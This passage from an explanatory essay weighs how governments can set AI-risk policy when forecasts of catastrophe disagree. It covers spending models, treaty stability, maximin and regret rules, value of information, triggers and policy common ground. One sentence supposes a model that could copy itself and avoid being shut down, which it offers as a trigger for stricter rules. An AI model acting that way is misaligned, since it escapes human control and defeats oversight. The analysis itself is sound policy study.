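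*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a case in which conflicting forecasts fall on the same side of a decision threshold. It examines whether scientific progress is still worthwhile if it also helps people cause biological catastrophes. The harm would cancel the benefits if such catastrophes killed an average of 0.16% of humanity a year, equivalent to half of humanity every 320 years. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply annual death rates of 0.0021% for superforecasters and 0.0385% for experts. The experts' rate is 18 times higher but still only about a quarter of the break-even rate.

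Higher estimates of AI risk would justify some large policies that lower estimates would not. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models a one-time risk of extinction that people can reduce by spending over about ten years. Even if only people alive today count, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year when the risk is 1%, and 8.3% when it is 0.5%. At 0.1% it is zero. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would therefore justify heavy spending, while the tournament superforecasters' 0.03% by 2050 would justify none.

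How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend was zero in a third of them, because the risk was low or hard to reduce. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their survey ranked risks by how dangerous they seemed to experts, and that they didn't ask how well anyone could reduce them.

### When would an agreement between rivals hold?

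In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how high p(doom) must be for rival powers to keep an agreement on AI. They study a proposed device on AI chips that could prove to other countries how the owner uses the chips, or block uses that a treaty forbids. In their model, two powers have agreed to limits on AI, and each must decide whether to cheat. If either cheats, the agreement collapses and both race to develop it.

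Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the cheater's chance of winning otherwise, the agreement holds when

U × (1 − p) × q < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(U × q).

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for U and 10% as a reasonable minimum for p(doom). With those values, the agreement holds if q, a cheater's chance of winning, is below 74%. Keeping U at 1.5, we can also work out how high p(doom) must be for the agreement to hold at other values of q.

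| Cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | p(doom) needed for the agreement to hold |
|---|---|
| 60% | None (it holds even at zero) |
| 70% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 100% | 33% |

(The paper says that nobody would cheat at any odds if p(doom) were above 1/U, or 67%. This is a slip, since the formula gives 1 − 1/U, or 33%.)

With good inspections, governments may therefore not need to agree about the danger. If inspectors catch cheating so early that q is only 60%, even a government that thinks the risk is zero should comply with the treaty. If a cheater could build enough of a lead to raise q to 80%, the treaty would survive only if both governments put p(doom) above 17%, so its survival would depend on the less worried one.

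The model may understate how attractive cheating is, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie point out that states would probably prefer defeat to extinction. The results also depend heavily on U. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, a q of 74% would require a p(doom) of about 32%.

### Rules for a precaution in the middle

The two models lead to different decisions about the 30-unit precaution. If the high model is right, taking it gives an expected loss of 190 units, with 160 from the remaining risk and 30 from the precaution itself. The table shows each choice's expected losses, worst case and greatest regret.

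| | High model right | Low model right | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 190 | 30.8 | 190 | 29.8 |
| Do nothing | 200 | 1 | 200 | 10 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. It favors the precaution, because an expected loss of 190 is better than one of 200. The rule has to compare expected losses here. If it compared final outcomes, it would reject every precaution that left some risk, because a loss of 30 plus the catastrophe is worse than the catastrophe alone.

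Minimax regret compares choices by how much worse each could be than the best one available. Taking the precaution loses 29.8 units more than necessary if the low model is right, while doing nothing loses 10 more than necessary if the high model is right. Doing nothing has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule selects it.

A person who goes by expected value needs w, her credence in the high model. The precaution pays when

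10w > 29.8(1 − w),

or when w is above about 75%.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody takes can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose the government could also ban AI, which would cost 100 units and remove all the risk. The greatest regret is now 100 for doing nothing, 99 for the ban and 90 for the precaution, so the rule selects the precaution it rejected before. Yet with the ban available, the precaution is never the best choice by expected value, because the ban is better than the precaution if w is above 43% and doing nothing is better than the precaution if w is below 75%.

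### Does maximin bring Pascal-style reasoning back?

Maximin would require a person to pay 30 units for the precaution even if she were 99.9% sure that the low model is right and the expected benefit were only about 0.24 units. If someone proposed a third model with a 90% chance of catastrophe, she would have to pay up to 180 units. The rule requires her to act as if the worst model were true because it is the worst. Unlike Pascal's wager, which is an argument for believing in God, it doesn't require her to believe the model.

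Maximin also faces the problem of rival gods, because its recommendation depends on the worst scenario anyone includes. Suppose that in another model, the precaution itself has a 5% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe. The worst case for acting becomes about 240, and maximin now favors doing nothing.

Defenders of maximin therefore limit when it applies. As Sunstein explains, the philosopher John Rawls thought it most suitable when there are no reliable probabilities, when people care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and when the risky options could turn out unacceptably badly. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, imagines choosing between two options. With the first you either get $100 or get shot, and with the second you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second option looks sensible. Gardiner adds that the worst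 case must be realistic. This excludes Pascal's mugger, but someone still has to judge which dangers qualify, and people who put the probability of AI extinction near zero may say that it doesn't.

Sunstein thinks real policies seldom meet the condition about gains. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with other very bad dangers that have probabilities of up to 90%. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on one catastrophe of unknown probability and have nothing left for a disaster that was 90% likely.

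Some economists object that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it presupposes probabilities that people may not have. He suggests asking how much a precaution improves the worst case and what a society gives up for it. The precaution costing 30 improves the worst case by 10 units and could waste 29.8. The one costing 2 improves it by 38 and could waste 1.8, so the case for it is much stronger. When a catastrophe may be coming and waiting would be unwise, he supports strong protective measures, even if some prove unnecessary.

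### Acting only where the estimates agree

A more modest rule is to prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value on every credible estimate. With estimates of 0.1% and 20%, this means taking a precaution that costs less than 0.2 units and forgoing one that costs more than 40. The rule doesn't rank the options when the cost is in between. Its advantage is that nobody has to accept a policy that would be a mistake by their own estimate.

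However, one outlier can prevent a verdict. If 99 credible estimates were 20% and one was 0.1%, the rule would give no verdict on the precaution costing 2, which would bring a net gain of 38 under the first 99 estimates and a net loss of 1.8 under the last. When the rule gives no verdict, the outcome depends on existing law. Companies will go ahead if the law lets them build AI until a government stops them, and will have to wait if it requires permission first.

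### Finding out first

Suppose the official has a 30% credence in the high model. Taking the precaution costing 30 would lose her 17.9 units on average, so she should do nothing. But if she could learn which model was right before deciding, there would be a 30% chance that she would take the precaution and gain 10 units. Learning the answer is therefore worth

0.3 × 10 = 3 units,

and she should pay up to that much for it.

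The value of the information depends on how close she is to changing her mind. It reaches about 7.5 units at a credence of 75%, where the two choices are equally good. At 99% it falls to 0.3, because she would almost certainly take the precaution anyway.

Research can also give the wrong answer. If a study identifies the right model 90% of the time, its value at a 30% credence in the high model falls from 3 units to about 0.6. If it is right only 80% of the time, it is worth nothing to her, because even a result in favor of the high model would raise her credence to just 63%, and she would still do nothing.

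Waiting helps less if the precaution loses effectiveness in the meantime. If it became a quarter less effective, it would prevent only 30 units of loss under the high model, which is exactly what it costs, so the answer would come too late to be useful. If the precaution costs 2 units, she should usually act at once. Acting at once gains 10.1 units on average, and learning the answer first would add less than 1.3. That advantage would disappear if waiting made the precaution about a tenth less effective.

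US government guidance in effect until 2023 allowed agencies to put off a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency may be unable to calculate those costs because it lacks the information it is waiting for.

LEAP's median expert puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, or 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone with those estimates might wait to see how fast AI progresses before taking a precaution with a break-even probability of 6%, since rapid progress would make it worthwhile. She has no such reason to delay a precaution that breaks even at 1%, because it would be worthwhile even if progress were slow.

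### Reversible steps and triggers

A government may be able to buy a precaution in stages. Suppose it can spend 3 of the 30 units now, perhaps on training inspectors, and pay the other 27 only if the high model proves right. If it gives that model a 30% chance of being right, it has a 30% chance of gaining 10 units and a 70% chance of losing 3, for an average gain of 0.9. Preparing early makes sense if the government couldn't start from scratch once it knew which model was right.

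Some decisions are also easier to undo than others. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A government can restore access later, but a company that lets anyone download a model can't take back the copies. A pause in development could be hard to reverse too, if wolajacy is right that it would destroy investment momentum.

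Aarne and Petrie consider chip rules that start strict and can only be loosened. A treaty could ban all very large computations, then exempt the kinds that prove safe. They think this might suit a world in which a major accident has convinced everyone that the danger is real but hasn't shown how large it is. In many other cases, they think it would be better to start with permissive rules and tighten them if new evidence justified it.

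Tightening the rules later may be difficult because companies will have more to lose by then. Governments can address this by agreeing in advance on what would trigger stricter rules. For example, companies might have to stop training larger models if independent testers found that an existing model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A skeptic might accept this rule because she doesn't expect testers to find such a model.

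The 2023 collaboration shows a weakness in that plan. Blake, the skeptic in the median pair, would hardly change his estimate if testers found these abilities, so he would still think the restrictions were unjustified when they took effect. He might accept the plan anyway in return for fewer rules now, but he would have a reason to break the agreement later.

A trigger works better if it would also change the skeptic's mind. Actual harm might do that, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters have similar expectations about its timing. If AI ever causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, both groups see an even chance that it will happen by 2035. But such an event might reveal little about the risk of extinction, and a larger catastrophe could come without warning.

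### Policies that both camps support

People who disagree about the long-term danger can still agree on much current policy. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three contributors to the *AI 2027* scenario write with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. All five want more alignment research, independent audits, whistleblower protection, and government staff who understand AI. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

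Their reasons partly differ. The *AI 2027* writers think solving alignment is essential, because they expect other controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps but expect to rely on other controls. Both groups oppose secret attempts to make AI improve itself rapidly, though only the *AI 2027* writers expect such attempts to lead to superintelligence. The two groups are also working together on ways to measure which of the two futures is approaching.

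Opponents who agree can both be wrong, and these two sides agree mostly about the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a guide to "AI as Normal Technology" why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews.

Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament similarly agreed about priorities, despite their very different estimates of the risk from AI. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when they said how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among several existential risks.

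A third question asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these risks. AI again came first, except in the superforecasters' final survey, where nuclear risk came first. Hadshar suggests that forecasters saw AI as underfunded compared with other dangers. It can make sense to spend the next dollar on a small risk if few people are working on it. But the participants were dividing fixed budgets, so their answers don't show whether they would agree on how large the budget for AI should be.

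### When people differ about values too

Two people can agree on p(doom) and still want different policies. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction worth accepting for AI that brings economic growth of 30% a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the answer is 45%. If the benefit of extra wealth shrinks a little faster than that, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, the answer is 0.28%. (The paper's text also gives 0.0028% for this case, but its calculations support 0.28%.) Two people who both put the risk at 2% could therefore disagree about whether to build such an AI because they value extra wealth differently.

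The acceptable risk also depends on what else AI might do. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) finds that people who are quite averse to risk should accept a chance of extinction of no more than 2% for faster growth, but about 25% if AI would also halve death rates. The reasoning is that dying from AI is no worse for a person than dying of cancer. Someone who also cares whether humanity continues would reject that comparison, because people who die of cancer leave others behind.

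When a group differs about both probabilities and values, averaging the probabilities and the values separately can lead to a choice that nobody wants. Suppose two officials are considering a precaution that costs 5 units and removes a fifth of the risk. One puts the risk at 20% and the loss at 100 units. The other puts the risk at 1% but the loss at 2,000, because she counts future generations.

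| | Probability | Loss | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 20% | 100 | 4 |
| Second official | 1% | 2,000 | 4 |
| Averages | 10.5% | 1,050 | 22 |

Both officials would reject the precaution, but a committee that used the averages of their probabilities and losses would be willing to pay more than four times its price. The averages combine one official's high probability with the other's large loss, though neither official holds both views. Averaging the final values instead gives 4 and respects their agreement, but an official could then gain influence by exaggerating how much she cares.

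A unanimous group isn't always worth following, though, because people can support the same policy for contradictory reasons. Suppose a government proposes to take over the development of advanced AI. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is dangerous. She values the takeover at 10 units if AI is dangerous and at −10 if it is safe, because the takeover would waste money. Ben thinks the chance of danger is 20%. He values the takeover at 10 units if AI is safe, because it would help domestic industry, and at −10 if AI is dangerous, because he doesn't trust the government with it.

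Each expects a gain of 6 units, so both vote yes. But if each gave the other's estimate the same weight as their own, both would arrive at 50% and expect no gain. Whatever AI turns out to be like, one of them will regret the vote and probably try to reverse it.

Before voting, Ana and Ben can check for this by asking whether each would still support the policy if the other were right about the danger. The takeover fails that test. Independent audits would probably pass, because even if AI were safe, Ana would want to know whether AI products worked as advertised, and Ben would want someone to inspect them if AI were dangerous.
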